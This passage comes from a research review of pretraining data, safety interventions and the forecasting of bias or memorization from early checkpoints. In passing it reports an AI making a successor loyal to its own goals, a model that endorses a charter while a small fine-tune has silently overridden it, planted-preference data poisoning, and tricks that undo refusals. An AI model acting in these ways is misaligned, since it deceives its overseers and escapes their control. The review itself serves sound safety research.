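Comparing the models at equal steering strength makes the results look more one-sided than they are, because the same strength did more damage to the 4chan model. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model caused similar prediction errors (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 vs. 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 vs. 13.3).

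The proposed explanation is that a model stores a rare concept in directions that overlap with those of other concepts, so suppressing the rare concept also disturbs the others. In a toy experiment, a tiny model represented 12 patterns in four dimensions. As the rarest patterns became more common in the training data, they overlapped less with the others. Probe results from the 1B models are consistent with this explanation, but training on 25% 4chan text raised average probe accuracy by only about one percentage point.

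The steered models were least toxic with 10% 4chan text, and toxicity rose again above that share. The best share could be quite different for a larger model with a more varied corpus. The toxic text was present from the start of training, so the experiment provides evidence about whether to filter it out, but not about when to introduce it.

### Safety lessons after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7B-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the training data changed. Each model began with text that a filter had judged safe, then switched to a mix that also included material derived from harmful web pages. The researchers rewrote some of these pages to explain why an action was dangerous, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful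 request. In one version of the experiment, they also inserted a marker for unsafe content at random points in harmful text.

Sam and colleagues changed the training data at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, using both ordinary sampling and SafeBeam, a search method that drops a continuation when the model predicts that the unsafe-content marker will come next.

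| Stage or test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics problems | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimized to defeat refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text complied most often. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn the basics of language before it can learn from safety data, while more repetition helps it learn the link between harmful text and its marker. Starting earlier also made it easier for probes to distinguish safe text from unsafe text.

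Early safety training showed no sign of reducing general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the model that had safety training from the start, 36.7% for the one that began it 20% of the way through training, 35.6% for the one that began it at 60%, and 36.1% for the one that never had it.

The timing result is weaker than it first appears, because an earlier start also means more safety material. The mix that contained it covered 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too, since more safety text did not consistently make the models safer. That does not follow, because a moderate amount of safety text could work better than a large amount regardless of when it appears in training. Researchers could separate the effects of timing and amount by giving every model 120 billion tokens of the new mix, placed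 at the beginning, middle or end of training.

Luck may also have contributed. The five seeds behind the compliance results seem to be repeated samples from the same trained model, since SafeBeam, which involves no random sampling, shows no variation across them. If so, they don't measure how much the best starting point varies between training runs.

### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Introducing new data late in training worked well in a study of alignment, meaning whether an AI system acts as its developers intend. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9B-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They gave some models synthetic documents, such as news articles and story summaries, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well, and gave others documents in which it acts badly. The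 synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text.

The team tested the models on questions with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The "new topics" column below covers 1,503 questions for which the team had written no documents.

| Base model | Bad choices, topics covered by the documents | Bad choices, new topics |
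|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced bad choices more than removing discussion of AI did. The effect lasted through post-training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included good examples.

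Tice and colleagues then added the documents only during mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. In base models, adding them later had a larger effect. After post-training, the bad-choice rate was 13.2% when the good examples had appeared throughout and 15.2% when they had appeared only at the end. The late version used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. With one training run per condition, a two-point gap is too small to show that the early examples helped.

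A model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. When such documents appeared only late in training, the harm could persist. The first result resembles the finding on 4chan text, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same reason, that early exposure makes a behaviour easier to target later. Both results are evidence against a simple rule that harmful text does the most lasting damage when it comes first.

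### How long a late change lasts

The effects that Tice and colleagues found may have persisted because their post-training barely covered the same questions. They note that its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, while their documents concerned deception and power-seeking by AI systems.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They invented a trading company in which an AI assigns ships to routes, and trained models on documents describing an AI that follows a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the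 time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

The altered model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change. In a separate test, fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27B model, but did not teach them reliably.

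Preferences from pretraining can also fade even when later training doesn't deliberately oppose them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments in the pretraining text that favoured one named entity over another. About 40% of the resulting preference survived instruction tuning in a 65M-parameter model, but less than 15% did in the 709M and 1.3B models. If that trend continued at larger sizes, altering the pretraining text would matter less for large assistants than tests of their base models suggest. The 6.9B models of Tice and colleagues are evidence that the trend doesn't hold for every kind of tendency.

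Models may still retain what they learn better if they see the material earlier. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed set of music documents between pretraining and a later stage that used only music. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry to make them forget the music. Models that saw all the music documents in the later stage predicted music text best immediately after that stage. Moving some of the documents into pretraining made predictions worse at first but better after the chemistry training.

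The experiment used models of 135M and 1B parameters and measured prediction error on music, which is very different from measuring social stereotypes or moral views. But it shows why testing a model right after a late change to its training data can be misleading. The treatment with the best immediate result may also be the one whose effect fades fastest.

### Filter, correct late, stop early or repair afterwards?

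Filtering the corpus makes most sense for text whose contents a model should never learn. Filtering out toxic text has drawbacks, since the filtered models in these experiments were worse at recognizing abuse or harder to detoxify. A developer who discovers a problem after training also has to repeat the whole run to fix it by filtering.

Late correction takes much less compute. The last 7% of training for Pythia 6.9B takes roughly 2,300 of the 33,500 processor-hours needed for the full run, and each of Wang and colleagues' runs took at most 36 hours on four processors. Correcting late also leaves time to measure the bias first. But most of the experiments tested the effect immediately, so how long it lasts is uncertain.

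Stopping training early can help only with a tendency that appears late, such as the gap between "male" and "female" answers in Pythia 6.9B, and not with stereotype scores, which rise early.

Post-training is the usual choice, and it works better for some tendencies than others. It greatly reduced toxic output in OLMo models but hardly changed OLMo 2's stereotype score.

Biderman and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that developers rely too much on post-training, a habit they call "fix it in post", after the film industry phrase. Their main evidence is that such fixes break easily. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's refusals, and so can putting a harmful question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They also cite work finding that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning.

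They also give examples from image software. When DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which changed the pictures but not the model. Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, and after trying and failing for years to fix this, Google switched off primate recognition altogether.

Biderman and colleagues call the opposing view "safety pragmatism". It holds that people already use these systems and a full account of how bias develops could take years, so developers have to reduce harm with the tools they have. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term repairs are often necessary, but they argue that many failures keep returning because developers never address the cause. They think the study of training should add to existing safeguards, not replace them.

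The pragmatists have the stronger case for models that already exist. Most companies that build on an open model cannot repeat its pretraining, and the experiments on 4chan text suggest that preference training can work very well on a suitable base model. The effects of mid-training can be fragile too, since 164 examples were enough to override what Baines and colleagues had taught their model at that stage.

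For new models, the argument for intervening during pretraining is stronger, but developers do not yet know how much to change. The position paper gives the example of a developer who wants an image model to show women in each job as often as they hold it in US employment statistics. Using the same proportions in the training data doesn't produce that result, and no known training method does. Until researchers can predict the effect of a given change, intervening in pretraining will also involve trial and error, and each attempt will cost more.

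### Why early bias does not settle the matter

Most of the rise in stereotype scores comes in the first 40 billion tokens. This timing shows when a model first picks up the associations in its text, but not how long they would last if the text changed, so it isn't enough to establish that early intervention is the best choice.

Assume, as in the earlier calculation, that the influence of text halves every 10,000 steps. If researchers swapped the pronouns in the last 10,000 steps of a Pythia run, the swapped text would account for half of the final association. If they instead swapped them between steps 10,000 and 20,000 and then went back to ordinary text, the swapped text would account for about 0.01%. The bias would have appeared early in both runs, but only the late swap would have had a noticeable effect.

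The real advantage of a late change is probably smaller, because the learning rate is lower by then and each batch moves the weights less. Some early effects may also last much longer than this calculation assumes. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that early data can take up capacity in smaller models and leave them less able to fit later data. Mixing in a sample of the later data from the start helped, and larger models needed little or none of it to recover. Small models may therefore have a critical early period that large ones lack.

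The pronoun swap shows that a model can change late in training, but it has no early counterpart. Researchers could swap pronouns for 10,000 steps starting at step 1,000, 50,000 or 133,000 of the 1.4B Pythia run, using several data orders for each starting point. They should score every model when its swap ends, at the end of pretraining, after another 10,000 steps of ordinary text, and after the same post-training.

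The learning rate would still differ between the three swaps. The next-token models released with SwaFlow avoid this problem because their learning rate is constant. But most of the rise in stereotype scores may be over by their first checkpoint, at 40 billion tokens, so the earliest swap would have to start from the initial weights.

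## Can a finished model's bias and toxicity be forecast from early checkpoints?

A checkpoint from the first tenth of pretraining can predict a finished model's overall stereotype score to within two or three points, mainly because the score changes little after its early rise. Such a checkpoint is poor at predicting individual types of bias and tendencies that appear late. No published study appears to have forecast social bias or toxicity from early checkpoints and then checked the forecasts against the finished models. The evidence comes from published scores across checkpoints and from research on two related problems, predicting memorization and choosing training data.

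A developer might want any of three forecasts:

- **The final score of one run.** The developer has trained a model for a short time and wants to know its score at the end.
- **The ranking of several runs or data recipes.** Only the order matters here, so an error that affects every run equally does no harm.
- **The behaviour of a larger model.** The developer trains a small model first and assumes that the large one will resemble it.

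### Forecasting the final score of two runs

The CrowS-Pairs scores published by Yahia and colleagues allow a simple test of the first kind of forecast. The last checkpoint they scored in the first 10% of pretraining is step 11,000 for Pythia 1B and step 160,000 for OLMo 2 1B. The simplest forecast assumes that the score will stay where it is. A slightly more ambitious one fits a curve to the scores so far and extends it to the final step:

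score = a + b × log₁₀(step)

For Pythia, fitting this curve to the ten scores from step 1,000 to step 11,000 gives a = 38.0 and b = 3.50, so the score should rise by 3.5 points with each tenfold increase in steps. At step 143,000, where the logarithm is 5.155, the forecast is about 56.0%. For OLMo 2, fitting the same curve to the 18 scores from step 10,000 to step 160,000 gives a = 46.3 and b = 2.32.

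| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pretraining completed | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| Forecast if the score stays put | 52.7% | 57.7% |
| Forecast from the fitted curve | 56.0% | 60.8% |
| Actual final score | 55.9% | 59.7% |
| Error if the score stays put | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Error of the fitted curve | +0.1 | +1.1 |

(The errors come from unrounded scores.)

Variation between seeds gives a standard for judging these errors. If the 1B models vary as much as the ten 410M Pythia runs did, two runs that differ only in their seed will typically have final scores about 1.7 points apart. A forecast that misses by more than this is less accurate than using the final score of another such run as the prediction. For both models, carrying the early score forward misses by more than this, and the fitted curve misses by less.

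However, the curve's accuracy is sensitive to where the fit starts. Starting the Pythia fit at step 512 instead of step 1,000 raises the forecast to 57.9%, two points too high. Starting the OLMo 2 fit at step 30,000 lowers its forecast to 58.0%, 1.7 points too low. The near-perfect Pythia forecast was also partly luck, because that model's score was still changing by about a point between late checkpoints. Two runs are too few to choose a curve and a starting point. The ten 410M runs would be a better test, because researchers could choose the method using five of them and test it on the other five.

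A later checkpoint gives a more accurate forecast, even without a fitted curve. About 22% of the way through pretraining, the error from using the current score as the forecast falls to 1.1 points for Pythia and 0.7 for OLMo 2.

### Why the average is easy to forecast

A final score is easier to forecast when it plateaus early. The OLMo 2 score had completed 85% of its rise from the untrained model to the end of pretraining by step 160,000, and Pythia's had completed 73% by step 11,000. The total also changes less because rises and falls in different categories partly cancel out.

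Forecasts for single types of bias do not have this advantage. The table shows how far each score moved after the forecasting checkpoint, which is how far a forecast of no change would have missed:

| Bias type | Pythia 1B, change after step 11,000 | OLMo 2 1B, change after step 160,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +8.8 | −1.1 |
| Socioeconomic status | +7.9 | +5.3 |
| Disability | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| Nationality | +5.6 | +4.6 |
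| Sexual orientation | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| Race or colour | +3.5 | +0.2 |
| Gender | −1.9 | +1.6 |
| Physical appearance | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| Religion | −0.9 | +3.6 |
| Average size of the change | 4.6 | 2.7 |

Most of these changes are small enough that they could be due to differences between random seeds. The exception is socioeconomic status bias, which kept growing in both models after 10% of training. Its score rose in each by more than the 4.9 points that two seeds might plausibly differ by.

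In the gender row, Pythia 1B's final score was within a point of its score before training, so the untrained model, with random weights, gave a better forecast than the early checkpoint. An accurate forecast is evidence that an early checkpoint contained useful information only if it also beats a trivial guess.

Toxicity, like average bias, may be easy to forecast because it changes little after early training. In the OLMo 7B checkpoints tested by Waldis and colleagues, toxicity after toxic prompts barely changed after the first sixth of the run, so a forecast from that point would have been almost exactly right. A forecast from their first checkpoint, about 1% of the way through, would have been too low. But this is only one run, and without other seeds we can't tell what size of error matters.

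Extrapolating from early checkpoints cannot predict a tendency that has not yet appeared. The gap between "male" and "female" answers in Pythia 6.9B opened after step 80,000, so a forecast from the first 10% of training would have put it near zero. Extrapolation also fails when the training data changes. Sycophancy in the 7B OLMo 3 jumped within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, and no curve fitted to pretraining scores would have predicted this. The developer knows when the data will change and could briefly train an early checkpoint on the new mix, but it is unknown whether that checkpoint would respond as a late one does.

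### Which passages will a model memorize?

The most developed forecasting research concerns memorization. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict, with little compute, which training passages a large model would reproduce word for word. They used smaller finished models and earlier checkpoints of the 12B Pythia model as substitutes for the finished 12B model. If a substitute had memorized a passage, they predicted that the finished 12B model would too.

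Precision and recall measure how well this works. Precision is the share of the predicted passages that the large model does memorize. Recall is the share of the passages memorized by the large model that the substitute predicted. Recall matters more to a developer worried about private data, because a missed passage means training an expensive model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run.

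The table adds the approximate cost of each substitute, calculated from its number of parameters and the amount of text it had read:

| Substitute | Share of the 12B model's training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 12B model after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Finished 2.8B model | 23% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 12B model after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
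| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 12B model after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 12B model after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Suppose the finished 12B model memorizes 1,000 passages. The checkpoint at 16% of training would correctly flag 500 of them, miss the other 500, and wrongly flag about 45 more. Recall passes 0.9 only after most of the training budget has been used. So the finished model will probably memorize a passage that an early checkpoint flags, but the absence of a flag gives little assurance that it won't.

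The figures above give no reason to prefer partly trained models over smaller finished ones as predictors. At 58% of the compute, the finished 6.9B model had a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the partly trained 12B model. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the checkpoint tests seem to cover only the first 23 million sequences. People often cite this research as showing that partly trained models predict better, and Biderman and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2026 position paper. An early draft of the 2023 paper had reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The corrected version concludes that both methods are ineffective once compute is taken into account.

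The best choice also depends on how much compute is available. With less than about 1% of the compute needed for the full training run, a larger model trained briefly was the better predictor. With more than about 10%, the smallest model that could use all the available compute was better. Biderman and colleagues advise developers to train the trial model on any sensitive passages early, because they cannot test whether it memorizes text it has not yet been trained on.

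This is harder than forecasting an average stereotype score, because errors on individual passages do not cancel out. The equivalent for bias would be to forecast which sentence pairs a finished model will get wrong in the stereotyped direction. Measuring precision and recall there too would show whether an accurate forecast of the total hides many wrong forecasts for individual pairs.

### Later attempts to predict memorization

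*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a separate model to predict memorization from the context. The predictor worked better for larger language models and for passages they had not memorized.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found signs of memorization much earlier. They followed 128 passages through the training of Pythia 1B. The finished model could reproduce half of them, and the other half were controls that appeared about as often in the training text. For memorized passages that occurred more than five times, the average prediction error had diverged from that of the controls by step 256. For rarer passages, it had diverged by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

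To explain the separation, Eichin and colleagues measured what they call self-alignment. They simulated a training step on a passage and measured how closely the resulting weight change matched the direction that would improve the model's prediction of that passage. On this scale, where 1 is an exact match, frequently repeated memorized passages scored 0.3 to 0.4 for most of training, rarer ones about 0.25 and the controls 0.18. Combining measures of this kind with prediction error gave better predictions than prediction error alone, especially early in training and in larger models.

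A difference between averages is not enough to make a usable warning system. Half of the test passages were memorized, whereas in a real corpus very few are. If 1% of passages will be memorized and a test is right 90% of the time for both kinds of passage, then out of 10,000 passages it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that will be memorized. It would also wrongly flag 990 others, so its precision would be only 8%. The set of memorized passages is also unstable. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that the earlier research had listed as memorized, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

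Prediction works better for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to new data. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned a model once on a million passages, recorded which ones it memorized, and trained a classifier to predict which passages would be memorized. The classifier uses only measurements taken before fine-tuning: how compressible the passage is, how well the model predicts it, and how much one training step on it would improve that prediction.

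The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.9 in most cases, but its practical value varied with the data. For Pythia 1.4B, the 1% of passages it ranked as riskiest contained 95% of the memorized passages from a set of web pages, but only 7% of those from a set of chatbot conversations. The method starts from a pretrained model, and the classifier has to be trained on one finished fine-tuning run. The equivalent in pretraining would be a finished pretraining run, and a forecast is supposed to avoid that expense.

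### Choosing between data recipes with small models

A developer who wants the least biased of several corpora only needs to know which one will lead to the lowest final bias score, not what each score will be. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of forecast for general ability. They trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, with three seeds per combination, although most of the repeat runs below 1B stopped early. They then compared the recipes in pairs and checked how often the better one at a small size was also better at 1B.

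The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Ranking the recipes by the results of 150M-parameter models picked the right one in about 80% of the pairs, using roughly 2% of the computation of a 1B run. Eight methods that fitted curves to several model sizes did no better than this simple ranking. Checkpoints from partly trained models were as useful for this purpose as smaller finished models trained with the same amount of computation.

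How well results could be predicted depended heavily on the test. Scores on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, were predictable from very small models, while scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were barely predictable even from partly trained 1B models. Much of the difference comes from how much a test's scores differ between training-data recipes and how much they vary between random seeds. Magnusson and colleagues also found that the average probability a small model assigned to the right answer was often a better predictor than its accuracy. This suggests that a forecast of stereotype scores should start from the difference in log-probability between paired sentences, not from a count of the pairs in which the model favors the stereotype.

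Yahia and colleagues ran ten main tests, none of which measures bias or toxicity. They scored only the finished 1B models for bias, so they did not test whether small models could have predicted those scores.

Their scores do give a rough idea of how well such a forecast could work. The variance of the CrowS-Pairs scores across recipes is 1.77², or 3.13. If the seed alone contributes 1.21², or 1.46, as in the 410M Pythia runs, the recipes contribute the remaining 1.67, which is 53% of the total. Now suppose someone retrained all 25 models at full size with new seeds. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs that would keep the same order is

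½ + arcsin(0.53) ÷ π ≈ 68%

A small model is unlikely to predict the ranking better than a full-size repeat would. The estimate is sensitive to the two unusual Pythia runs whose training loss spiked. Without them, the seed contributes much less and the estimate rises to about 81%. Averaging several seeds per recipe would also help. The 1B DataDecide models have three seeds each, and the smaller ones are public too, so researchers could run this test without training new models.

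### From a small model to a larger one

The evidence is weakest for forecasts from one model size to another. Using the average CrowS-Pairs score of the ten 410M Pythia models to forecast Pythia 1B's score would give an error of 4.6 points, larger than the error from using the 1B model's own early score. For gender alone, the error would be only 0.1 points. With only one 1B run, it is impossible to tell whether model size or chance explains the difference between these results.

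Van der Wal and colleagues are more optimistic about predicting models' internal representations. They trained probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and recognizing sentiment, on models from 14M to 410M parameters. The representations changed at similar points in training at every size, and they conclude that trends in small models reliably predict those in larger ones. They did not show this for their measures of gender bias, which were noisier.

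Small models can also fail to predict what a larger model will do because some behaviour appears only in large models. The smallest Pythia model memorized only 20% of the passages that the 12B model memorized, although the 12B model memorized 96% of the passages that the smallest one did. A forecast for a frontier model would have to extrapolate over a much larger difference in size, with no public checkpoints near the target to test it on.

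### Forecasts of bias and safety

The 2026 position paper treats forecasting bias and safety from early training as a goal not yet achieved. Developers can already predict a model's average prediction error from its size and computing budget, and have had some success predicting scores on ability tests. The paper describes fairness research as further behind. It cites the original Pythia study and the study of the late gender gap as steps towards predicting social bias from smaller models, but neither study tested a forecast.

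The closest attempt at a direct forecast again concerns fine-tuning. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether harmless-looking training data will give a model an unintended bias or make it less safe. They run the candidate data through the model, average the activations, and add this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the answers become biased, they expect fine-tuning on the data to have a similar effect. The method doesn't change the model's weights and uses about 20% of the compute that fine-tuning would need.

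In tests on three models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, the method predicted unintended behaviour that appeared after fine-tuning. It relies on the model already having representations that the new data can activate. A checkpoint from the first few percent of pretraining may not have them yet, so success with finished models is little evidence that the method would work on one that early.
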